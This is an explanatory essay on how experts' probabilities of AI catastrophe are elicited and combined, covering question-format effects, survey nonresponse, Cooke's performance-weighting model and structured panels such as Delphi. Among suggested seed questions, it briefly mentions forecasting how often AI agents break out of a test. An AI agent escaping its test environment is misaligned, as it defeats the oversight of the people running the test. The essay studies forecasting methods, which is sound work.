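In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace replies that, to her knowledge, the effect has appeared only once, is surprisingly large, and may not occur in people with a highly quantitative education. She also questions why answers given beside rare examples should be more reliable than ordinary ones. She argues that people who think about AI risk for a long time will come across other rare events anyway, so if such comparisons reliably produced tiny estimates, the people who had thought most should give the lowest numbers. But in ESPAI, those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought little.

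That is some evidence against a huge effect among researchers, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think about a risk because it already worries them. Reading about AI for years is also different from seeing a list of rare events beside the answer box. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute also expected a smaller effect in the institute's tournament, because most of its experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probability.

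Even a much smaller effect among researchers could still matter. The public's estimate of extinction fell by about 13.6 in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), a scale on which doubling the odds is always the same step. If researchers moved a tenth as far, a 5% estimate would drop to about 1.3%. Nobody knows whether they would. Karger said in September 2024 that his team had not yet tried the format on experts or superforecasters. Giving the 1-in-X version to a random subset of the AI researchers who take ESPAI could settle the question for that group.

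### Feeling, anchoring or trouble with small numbers?

Fear alone almost certainly can't explain a 750,000-fold change. The same people answered both times, and they had no obvious reason to be much less afraid of extinction the second time. Reading about lightning and presidents may have put the danger in perspective, but no experiment on fear has changed estimates by anywhere near this much.

A better explanation is that many of them had no definite number in mind. Karger suggests that people who give a low probability often can't distinguish 2% from 1 in 300,000. He mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI and, as he recalls, put the chance at around 15%. Someone like this uses a number mainly to express an attitude such as "unlikely, but worth taking seriously", and the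 answer format determines which number seems to fit.

Feeling can still affect this translation. The most direct evidence comes from Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, who studied clinicians judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Clinicians saw a patient as much more dangerous when the risk was given as a frequency, such as 2 out of 10, than when it was given as 20%. *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up study, reports that they were also more likely to keep a patient in the hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than after reading "20% likely". Slovic and colleagues attribute the difference to the more frightening images that frequencies evoke, of actual people hurting someone.

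These clinicians were experts judging a risk within their own profession, so the result is more relevant to AI surveys than most experiments on students. But it mainly concerns how people react to a probability they have been given. For example, a reader of an AI survey might be more alarmed by "1 in 20" than by "5%", even though the risk is the same.

When the clinicians had to produce the numbers themselves, the effect reversed, and they gave lower estimates on a frequency scale than on a percentage scale. Instruction in making such judgments did not remove the difference. This makes sense if people choose a number that feels as alarming as they think the danger is. If 10 out of 100 feels about as alarming to a clinician as 20%, she will give a lower number on the frequency scale even if she is equally worried about the patient. An AI researcher could do the same when estimating the risk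 of extinction.

This probably explains only a small part of the gap in the XPT survey, because it is harder to picture 15 million human civilizations, one of which dies out, than a hundred patients. The list of examples and people's difficulty with very small numbers more likely account for most of the gap.

It is also unclear which format is more accurate. At the time of the interview, Karger was working on a large experiment comparing formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats do better than others. Such tests can show which format gets more accurate estimates of small probabilities, but the probability of extinction may not be small.

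### When details make an outcome seem likelier

*Communicating Violence Risk* points out that if frightening images raise perceived risk, a vivid description should too. A description can also raise probability estimates without frightening anyone. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union the following year, and another group to estimate the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a break. The second group's typical estimate was more than three times as high, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion gave the second group a reason why relations might break down, and the first group may not have thought of one.

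Adding detail to a scenario tends to make it easier to imagine but less likely to come true in full. If a scenario contains five independent developments and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A reader who finds every step believable may give the whole scenario a probability much closer to 80%. The risk of overestimating is greatest in surveys that describe a catastrophe step by step, but scenarios about timelines have the same problem.

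LEAP's first survey used a question more than three pages long to describe slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The Forecasting Research Institute originally reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance.

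LEAP had asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal explained why it matters. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. She expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, because people will disagree about what they have seen. Her best forecast of the share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%, well above the 20% chance she gives rapid progress.

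Even that calculation depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores these answers by squared error, so experts do best by giving an average like the 34% above. If it used absolute error, she would do best to answer 20%, the share she expects in the likelier case. Few respondents can have worked this out during a long survey. Titotal suspects that many just gave their probability of rapid progress, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted making this mistake, so nobody can be sure what the 23% means. Aigazine reported it as the chance of rapid progress, and any calculation of catastrophe risk that uses it this way is only approximate.

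The institute corrected its report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended asking about panelists' votes, which anyone can count, because nobody can objectively score a forecast of "rapid progress". They also said that the report's main findings draw on many other questions. Both points are fair, but an organizer who wants experts' own opinions still has to ask for them. Titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions that can be scored.

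Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario contains a lot of progress. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Panelists had no option for anything slower, and people may treat the lowest option on a list as the least that could reasonably happen. The LEAP team replied that "best matching" also covers slower outcomes and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

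Bouchard gave AI much less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the slow scenario's abilities by 2030. That now looks far too pessimistic for the software part, because AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But the objection to the format doesn't depend on his forecast. The average expert expected 28% of votes for slow progress and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. If people tend to spread votes evenly across the options, a fourth option for very little progress would probably have received some votes just because it was listed.

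### Who takes part

Random assignment of questions can't correct for differences between the people who answer a survey and those who ignore it. In 2023, AI Impacts reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. It announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. After a pilot study showed that payment raised the response rate, it paid everyone. In 2022 it had tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. The logos made no clear difference to the response rate.

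Of the respondents who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, and on average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Respondents therefore did not quit in large numbers when asked about extinction.

AI Impacts' best evidence on whether worried respondents skewed the results is how much people had thought about the subject. Only 10.3% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimate of extinction risk was still 5% among those who had thought about them "a little" or "very little", so people especially worried about AI did not produce the 5% median, even if they were keener than others to reply.

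This check is better at detecting too many worried respondents than too few dismissive ones. A researcher who considers the subject silly has probably thought little about it, and if she also ignores the survey, she is missing from the group that AI Impacts used for the check.

The critics quoted in Scientific American give some reason to suspect that such people are missing. Thomas Dietterich, who declined after reading the questions, objected that some of them required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. That criticism is fair for the question about long-run outcomes, but the three extinction questions did not include this assumption, and their medians were at least as high. Other critics noted that AI Impacts has received money from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement in which many people see AI as a threat to humanity's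 survival. Grace replied that her colleagues' opinions about the risk vary more than people think, and argued that researchers' views on extinction deserve at least one survey.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers. She correctly suspected that busy senior researchers would be underrepresented. People with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as others, but their lower response rate barely affected the result. Of the highly cited people who did respond, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. Among people with 20 or more years in their field, the share was 48%, so their median was slightly below 5%.

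Some gaps in the sample probably lowered the estimate of extinction risk. Researchers in Asia were less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied there gave a median of 10%.

### How many missing skeptics would change the median?

A simple calculation shows how far the 5% median depends on the people who did not reply. Let r be the response rate, 0.15, and s the share of respondents who gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome, 0.578. Suppose a fraction f of the non-respondents would all have answered below 5%, while the other non-respondents would have answered like the respondents. The share of all invited researchers at 5% or above is then

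rs + (1 − r)(1 − f)s = s[1 − (1 − r)f].

The median drops below 5% when this share falls below one half, which happens when

f > (1 − 0.5/s)/(1 − r) = (1 − 0.5/0.578)/0.85 ≈ 0.16.

Among respondents, 42% answered below 5%. The true median would be below 5% if more than about 51% of non-respondents would have done the same. This would be the case if about 16% of non-respondents, or roughly 2,500 people, would all have answered below 5% and the rest would have answered as respondents did. A nine-point difference between respondents and non-respondents is entirely possible.

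There is very little evidence about whether the difference is that large. In 2024, AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they had declined. Only 12 answered, including two whose reasons included wanting to prevent the effects they expected from such research. Two out of 12 is about 17%, but a sample of 12 is almost worthless, and people who object to a survey don't all think the risk is below 5%. Grace roughly estimates that 10% of non-respondents decline because of their opinions, and she thinks even that is unlikely. At 10%, the median would stay at 5%.

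Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey but answered nothing. If all of them would have put the risk of extinction below 5%, including them would lower the share at 5% or above from 57.8% to about 49%, just enough to lower the median. But many of them probably left before learning that the survey asked about extinction, since of the pages they could reach, only the third mentioned it.

If enough skeptics are missing from the sample, the true median is probably the next lower common answer, perhaps 2% or 3%. That would still be a serious risk, and the difference would be much smaller than the shift in the public's answers when the format changed.

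Selection may be a bigger problem in the XPT, which required months of work. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the gap between the two groups' forecasts may partly reflect the communities they came from. The effect of selection can't be bounded as it can for ESPAI, because the experts applied to take part and nobody knows how many others saw the call but did not apply.

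## Can test questions show whose judgment deserves more weight?

Most AI surveys count every expert equally, so a researcher who has misjudged AI progress for years has as much influence on the median as one who has usually been right. Organizers can instead use performance weighting, which gives more influence to experts who did better on seed questions, whose answers the organizers know or soon will. If strong feelings make some people poor forecasters in general, organizers might be able to identify them by their answers to seed questions.

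The best-known version is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Scientists have used it to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels and to judge hazards during the volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. For one seed question, in a study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. Nobody expected the experts to know this, but someone who understands food safety should be able to give a sensible range.

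### How the classical model works

Each expert answers every question with three numbers, called quantiles. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below her 5% quantile, a 50% chance that it is below her 50% quantile (her median), and a 95% chance that it is below her 95% quantile. The three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, to which she assigns probabilities p₁ = 0.05, p₂ = 0.45, p₃ = 0.45 and p₄ = 0.05.

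Once the organizers know the answers to M seed questions, they work out the shares of true values that fell in each of her intervals, s₁ to s₄. They then calculate how far these shares are from the probabilities she gave:

D = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)],

where ln is the natural logarithm. D is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The expert's statistical accuracy score, C, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by bad luck. Organizers look this up in a standard statistical distribution, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

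Suppose ten seed questions asked experts for the dates by which they thought AI had a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of reaching certain milestones, and AI has since reached all ten. For expert A, one milestone arrived before the 5% date, four between the 5% and 50% dates, four between the 50% and 95% dates, and one after the 95% date. The expected numbers are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5, so A's result is as close as anyone can get with ten questions. For expert B, the numbers are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Four milestones arrived so early that B had given each at most a 5% chance of arriving by then. A's accuracy score is about 0.83 and B's is about 0.006.

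An expert could do well on accuracy alone by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the organizers take a range that covers every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extend it by 10% at each end. Let r₁ to r₄ be the shares of this range that an expert's four intervals take up. Her information score for the question is

p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

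and her overall score, I, is the average over all the seed questions. A higher score means that she concentrated her probability in a smaller part of the range. For a quantity that can lie anywhere from 0 to 100, Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, calculate that quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while quantiles of 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14.

An expert's weight is proportional to C × I if C is at least the cutoff α, and is zero otherwise. The organizers scale these products so that the weights add up to 100%, then use the weights to average the experts' probability distributions. In the table, A has an information score of 0.55 and B has 1.14, a gap that would arise if B's ranges were typically half as wide as A's.

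| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Distance from the stated probabilities (D) | 0.89 | 12.3 |
| Accuracy score (C) | 0.83 | 0.006 |
| Information score (I) | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| C × I | 0.46 | 0.007 |
| Weight without a cutoff | 98% | 2% |
| Weight with a cutoff of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

B's narrower ranges barely increase B's weight. Information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three, while accuracy scores can differ by a factor of thousands or more, so accuracy almost always determines the weights. Cooke intended this because he did not want experts to be able to make up for inaccuracy with confidence.

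Organizers can set the cutoff at a conventional level such as 0.05, set it so low that every expert gets some weight, or pick whichever value gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. The last option typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight, according to *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022).

*Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a study of the economic damage done by invasive species in the North American Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions, such as the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in a year. Their accuracy scores ranged from about two in a billion to 0.45. One expert received 65% of the weight, another 35%, and the other seven none. The expert with the narrowest ranges had the lowest accuracy.

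### Do the weights improve forecasts?

Experts need some kind of check. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) examined 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Although the experts were answering questions about their own fields, about three-quarters of them had accuracy scores below 0.05, which a perfectly calibrated expert would get only about one time in 20.

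Cooke and his coauthors also compared three ways of turning a panel's answers into a single best guess. The baseline was the plain average of the experts' medians. The second method combined the experts' full distributions with equal weights and took the median of the result. The third did the same with performance weights. The baseline's error was typically 1.46 times as large as the second method's and 1.65 times as large as the third's. They describe these results as improvements of 46% and 65%, which correspond to reductions of about 32% and 39% in the baseline's error.

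Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining the whole distributions. On the ground beef question, for example, the average of the 48 medians was 533, while the median of the combined distribution was close to the true 200 whether experts were weighted equally or by performance. Switching from equal to performance weights reduced the typical error by only about another 12%. The real reduction may be smaller, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to measure the errors.

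Their 2019 draft, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, had reported improvements of 43% with performance weights and 29% with equal weights over the same baseline. These figures can't be compared fairly because the 43% came from a weighted average of medians and the 29% from the median of a combined distribution. With the median of a combined distribution, the draft's figure for performance weights was 58%.

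A stricter test uses some seed questions to set the weights and others to judge the result. In a study with ten seed questions, Cooke and colleagues set the weights on eight, tested them on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weights had a higher combined score (accuracy times information) than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights scoring higher in at least 42 studies would be about two in 10 million.

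The gain came entirely from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the average accuracy score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Narrower ranges help an engineer decide how high to build a sea wall, but they are less obviously useful in AI forecasting, where experts have often been surprised and false precision might do more harm than a wide range.

Performance weighting also needs at least one good expert. In studies where the best expert had an accuracy score above 0.5, the combined score was typically 2.1 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights. In the other studies it was 1.2 times as high.

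### Objections and replies

In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen questioned whether performance weights would still do better on questions not used to set them. He tested this by leaving out one seed question at a time, calculating the weights from the rest and checking the forecast for the missing question. This and other early tests gave mixed results.

Colson and Cooke report Cooke's reply that leaving out one question is unfair to performance weights. If an expert did badly on a question, removing it raises her weight exactly when the weights are tested on that question. For example, if the organizers leave out one of the four milestones that arrived too early for Expert B, B's accuracy score rises from 0.006 to 0.039. B's score is then more than six times as high for a milestone that B got badly wrong. The reply is convincing, and holding out a fifth of the questions instead of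 one should reduce the problem, though it can't remove it.

Differences between experts may also be mostly luck. Someone may be tired or distracted that day, or the questions may happen to suit her. To test this, Cooke and colleagues took each panel's answers to each question and assigned them at random to imaginary experts, 1,000 times per study. If the real experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average accuracy score should have exceeded 95% of the scrambled panels' averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

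This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at giving ranges. It also suggests that a seed test mostly picks up lasting habits, such as giving ranges that are too narrow, rather than an expert's mood that day.

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe make a more basic objection in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), arguing that unequal weights are unlikely to bring much benefit because a reliable and valid measure of expertise is so hard to construct. The scrambling test answers the concern about reliability but not the one about validity, because it compares experts only on the seed questions, and organizers want to know how they compare on other questions.

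Peer ratings and citation counts are no better than test questions for deciding whose judgment deserves more weight. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another matched years of experience and publication records but not actual performance. Weighting experts by scientific citations can also produce badly calibrated forecasts. This matters for AI because journalists often quote a few famous researchers' probabilities of catastrophe as if fame showed that their forecasts were accurate.

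The scoring is also crude. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical answers except that, on four of ten questions, one expert's median was exactly right. The model counts a true value equal to the median as falling below it, so the more precise expert got an accuracy score of 0.39 and the other got 0.83. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such differences, but the model bases its weights on these scores and would give the less precise expert about twice as much influence.

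Concentrating the weight on a few people can also undo a benefit of averaging, which cancels out much of the error from individual moods. In 13 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, their preferred version of the model gave all the weight to one person. If that person dreaded the outcome, no one else's answers would offset the effect of that dread.

### Which AI questions could serve as seeds?

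Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people and the results don't predict performance in the experts' own field. Seed questions should resemble the survey's real questions. According to Hanea and Nane, the best seed questions ask for forecasts in the same field, with answers that will appear soon after the survey. Questions about the past or about neighboring subjects are second best.

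AI offers many test questions of the best kind. Experts could forecast the highest score on a benchmark at the end of the year, the longest software task that a model can complete, or the revenue of the largest AI companies, all of which have a definite value on a set date. Forecasts of when a milestone will arrive are harder to score, because a milestone that hasn't arrived has no date to compare with the forecast. If organizers scored only the milestones that had arrived, they would be selecting the ones that came early, and experts who had expected slow progress would look worse than they are.

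Questions about the past are riskier in AI surveys because respondents can look up the answers or ask a chatbot. An evaluation group could help organizers avoid this problem by sharing unpublished measurements to base questions on.

Seed questions about AI quickly stop distinguishing good forecasters from bad ones. FrontierMath scores were hard to forecast for about two years, but the best score is now 94%, so nearly everyone would give the same narrow range for next year. Organizers would have to keep writing new questions, so experts' scores from different years would come from different tests.

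The results can also become outdated. A good score from 2025 could reflect skill or a habit of expecting fast progress in a year when progress was fast. If progress slows, the same habit will make the expert wrong.

The accuracy formula also treats each seed question as separate evidence, but one unexpectedly capable model can bring several milestones forward at once. If B's ten milestones carried only as much information as four independent ones, M would be 4 and B's accuracy score would rise from 0.006 to about 0.18, well above the usual cutoff. Luck matters a great deal even if the milestones are independent. If two of the four early milestones had arrived just after B's 5% dates instead of just before them, B's score would have been 0.19 and B's weight would have risen from 2% to about 32%.

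More questions on more varied subjects would help. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, as part of a workshop lasting a day or more. ESPAI is too short to include them. Cooke and colleagues discourage sending questionnaires to large numbers of experts to measure uncertainty, and say this is very different from their own method. LEAP is a better candidate because its surveys are longer and its panelists already answer short-term questions that could form a track record over the years.

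### How accurate were the XPT's forecasts?

In the XPT, the same people made forecasts for the next few years and for the rest of the century, which makes it the best available test of whether seed questions would help with AI risk. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) describes the results for the tournament's 169 experts and superforecasters.

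Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave in 2022 to what actually happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

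The experts did better on all four. If we treat each group as a single forecaster and the four results as independent, we can multiply the ratios between the columns, which favors the experts by about 65 to 1. But the results all depended on language models improving faster than expected. If we count them as one surprise rather than four, the experts' advantage is between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

The experts' forecasts for climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tons that year, while superforecasters predicted 320,000 and experts 600,000. Experts seem to have expected more progress from new technology in general, which made their forecasts more accurate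 for AI but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon removal.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. The choice of seed questions would therefore have decided which group got more weight. Questions about AI benchmarks would have moved the combined estimate of extinction risk from AI toward the experts' median of 3%, and questions about climate technology would have moved it toward the superforecasters' 0.38%. Organizers who choose the questions after seeing how earlier ones turned out could get almost any estimate in between, even without meaning to.

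Benchmark questions are closer to the subject, but a forecaster who is right about how quickly AI will improve can still be wrong about how dangerous it will be. Including questions that technology enthusiasts tend to get wrong would at least keep the weights from simply rewarding enthusiasm.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and slow trends that continued. Organizers could include such a rule in the panel as an extra "expert", since the classical model can score a computer program the same way it scores a person. If the rule got most of the weight, that would be some evidence that the human judgments add little.

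### Did accurate forecasters worry more or less about extinction?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared each XPT participant's accuracy on short-term questions with their estimates of various long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This matters because a weighted average differs from a plain one only if the weights are related to the answers. If wᵢ is expert i's weight and xᵢ is her risk estimate,

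weighted average − plain average = covariance of w and x ÷ average weight.

If accurate forecasters are no more or less worried than others, the covariance is about zero and weighting should leave the average roughly where it was, but the average would rest on fewer people. A common measure of how many people a weighted average effectively represents is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the Great Lakes panel, with weights of 65% and 35%, that is 1.8 people instead of nine. Weighting the XPT that heavily would have made its risk estimates depend more on chance without moving them in any predictable direction.

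The result is weaker than it sounds because 38 questions measure skill poorly. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and concern about AI is 0.2, and only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflects lasting skill. The expected correlation in the data would be 0.2 × √0.25, or 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 169 people. Skill and concern may therefore be related, but nobody yet knows in which direction, and organizers would need to know that to justify using the weights.

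More XPT questions, including several about AI, will resolve in 2030, eight years after the forecasts. They will test forecasting over a longer period than most seed questions do.

### Good benchmark forecasts and fear of extinction

Seed questions about benchmarks could measure forecasting skill perfectly and still miss the effect of dread, the distortion that matters most in a catastrophe survey. Hardly anyone feels dread when asked about next year's score on a mathematics test. Suppose two experts have identical records on such questions, and the evidence alone would lead both to put the probability of extinction at 2%. One says 2%, but the other is frightened and says 10%. Because their records are identical, they get equal weight, and the average is 6%, the same as it would be without seed questions.

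Performance weighting would reduce this distortion only if frightened people also did worse on the neutral questions. If they did better, perhaps because they follow AI more closely, weighting would increase the distortion. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the general problem that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find and feedback on accuracy is slow.

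Evidence from other fields gives little reason to expect skill on test questions to carry over to questions about AI risk. Hanea and Nane see no reason to believe that good performance on one type of task transfers to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. Both tasks involved numbers in the experts' own field, whereas forecasting a benchmark and judging the chance of human extinction have much less in common.

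Another difference is that the classical model works with quantities that can take many values, such as dollars or dates, whereas ESPAI's extinction question asks for a single probability. A version for yes-or-no events exists, but according to Hanea and Nane, researchers have rarely used it and it needs many more seed questions.

Colson and Cooke say that expert judgment suits questions that measurement could in theory answer, such as how poisonous a new substance is to humans. They also note that there may be no expertise in predicting outcomes that depend heavily on how people behave. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on what companies and governments do, so even the best available expert may not predict it well.

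Seed questions are more promising for timeline forecasts. An expert who gives 5%, 50% and 95% dates for human-level AI is doing much the same thing as when she gives a range for next year's benchmark score. Seed questions will show whether her ranges are always too narrow, and if they are, her longer-term forecasts probably are too. That would be worth correcting whether it comes from excitement, pride or lack of practice.

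### Seeds that frighten people

Seed questions would be more relevant to forecasts of catastrophe if they aroused some of the same feelings. Experts could forecast how many serious AI incidents a public database will record next year, how much money criminals will steal using AI, or how many times AI agents will break out of a test.

Test questions work better when they ask experts to forecast counts of smaller incidents rather than the chances of rare disasters. Suppose a type of disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and one expert says 1% while a more frightened one says 5%. Their Brier scores will differ by only 0.0016 per question on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.008. It would therefore take about 100 independent questions for the average difference to reach two standard errors. With smaller incidents, each year's count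 shows how far off each expert was. But the count depends on how many incidents people report, which can rise after a scandal even if AI systems behave no worse.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Some put that chance at 20% and others at 0.12%. The institute wanted evidence about AI, but it could also use the same questions to grade the forecasters. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance to an alarming development that never happens, she learns something about both AI and her own judgment.

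The XPT also had short-term questions on frightening subjects, including nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Comparing each participant's accuracy on these with their accuracy on questions about renewable energy would be an easy first test of whether dread makes people worse at forecasting. The institute's summary gives only the accuracy for all 38 questions combined.

Asking similar questions at different dates would better isolate the effect of recent events. Every month, a panel could give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the number of AI incidents in the following month. In quiet months, about half of the results should fall below an expert's median. If eight out of ten fall below it in the months after a widely reported incident, she may be overreacting to the news. Ten such months wouldn't be enough to show this, because a calibrated forecaster would see eight or more results below the median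 about 5% of the time. Pooling the panel's forecasts would help less than it seems to, since everyone is forecasting the same ten numbers.

The AI 2025 survey came close to this design by accident, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. But different people answered before and after the announcement, so the results don't show which individuals overreacted. LEAP could show which of its panelists overreact if it kept asking them the same questions in quiet months as well as after dramatic ones.

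## Does structured discussion reduce distortion or spread it?

A frightened expert might correct her estimate if she had to explain it. Suppose she gives extinction from AI a 10% chance and her colleagues give it 1%. When they ask for her reasons, she may find that she has no argument for most of the difference. But if her colleagues have read the same alarming news, the conversation could just as easily raise her estimate to 20%. Organizers of expert panels have developed several procedures meant to get the benefit of discussion without this danger.

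### Three ways to run a panel

RAND, an American research organization, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes it as a process in which experts read the same briefing and privately give estimates with written reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments, including the arguments for unusual answers. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. A three-round study typically takes three to four months.

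The IDEA protocol has four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts research the question and give a private estimate, see one another's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, and then give a second private estimate. The organizers combine the second estimates mathematically, so the group doesn't have to agree. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and make people think critically.

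The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. It also starts with private judgments, which the facilitator shows to the group as probability curves. The experts discuss the curves, then agree on a single distribution to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This distribution may differ from what any of the experts believes.

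| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | Private | Private | Private |
| What experts see next | An anonymous summary of answers and reasons | One another's answers and reasons | One another's distributions |
| How they communicate | In writing, through the facilitator | In a facilitated discussion | In a facilitated discussion |
| Final estimate | Private, after one or more revisions | Private, after one revision | One distribution agreed by the group |

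The private first estimate in all three procedures protects against group influence because it records what each expert thought before hearing from the others. It can't remove a fear the expert already had, and it isn't fully independent of the group if the briefing lists other people's published estimates.

Experts are most likely to notice that an estimate was driven by feeling when they compare their reasons. An expert whose estimate rose because of upsetting news footage may have few reasons to support it. But people are good at finding reasons for conclusions they have already reached, so comparing reasons works best when someone in the group disagrees and is willing to question the reasons given.

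Feedback can also spread distortion. Delphi's written summaries hide who said what and how frightened they sounded, but they show each expert where the majority stands, and an unsure expert may move toward it. An IDEA discussion lets people challenge a weak argument immediately, but an eloquent, anxious speaker may sway the group. The second private estimate then matters a great deal, because someone who nodded along in the meeting can still write down what she thinks. SHELF has no second private estimate, so a calm expert in an alarmed group has to persuade the others or give way, and the agreed distribution won't show that she disagreed.

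### What happens when people see one another's answers

In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues published an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich answered factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in a year. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between attempts, some learned the average answer in their group, some saw everyone's answers, and some saw nothing. Seeing other people's answers narrowed the range of answers and made the students more confident, but it didn't reliably make the group's average more accurate.

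When experts' answers move closer together over the rounds of a Delphi study, that is weak evidence that the answers have improved. Experts can converge because they have exchanged information or because each of them has moved toward the group's middle answer after seeing it.

Joshua Becker and colleagues got a more hopeful result in 2017 with 1,360 people recruited online, who estimated quantities such as the number of candies in a jar. In some groups of 40, everyone saw the answers of four others, and the group's average became more accurate. In other groups, one person at the center had far more influence than the rest. The average tended to move toward that person's answer, which could make it less accurate.

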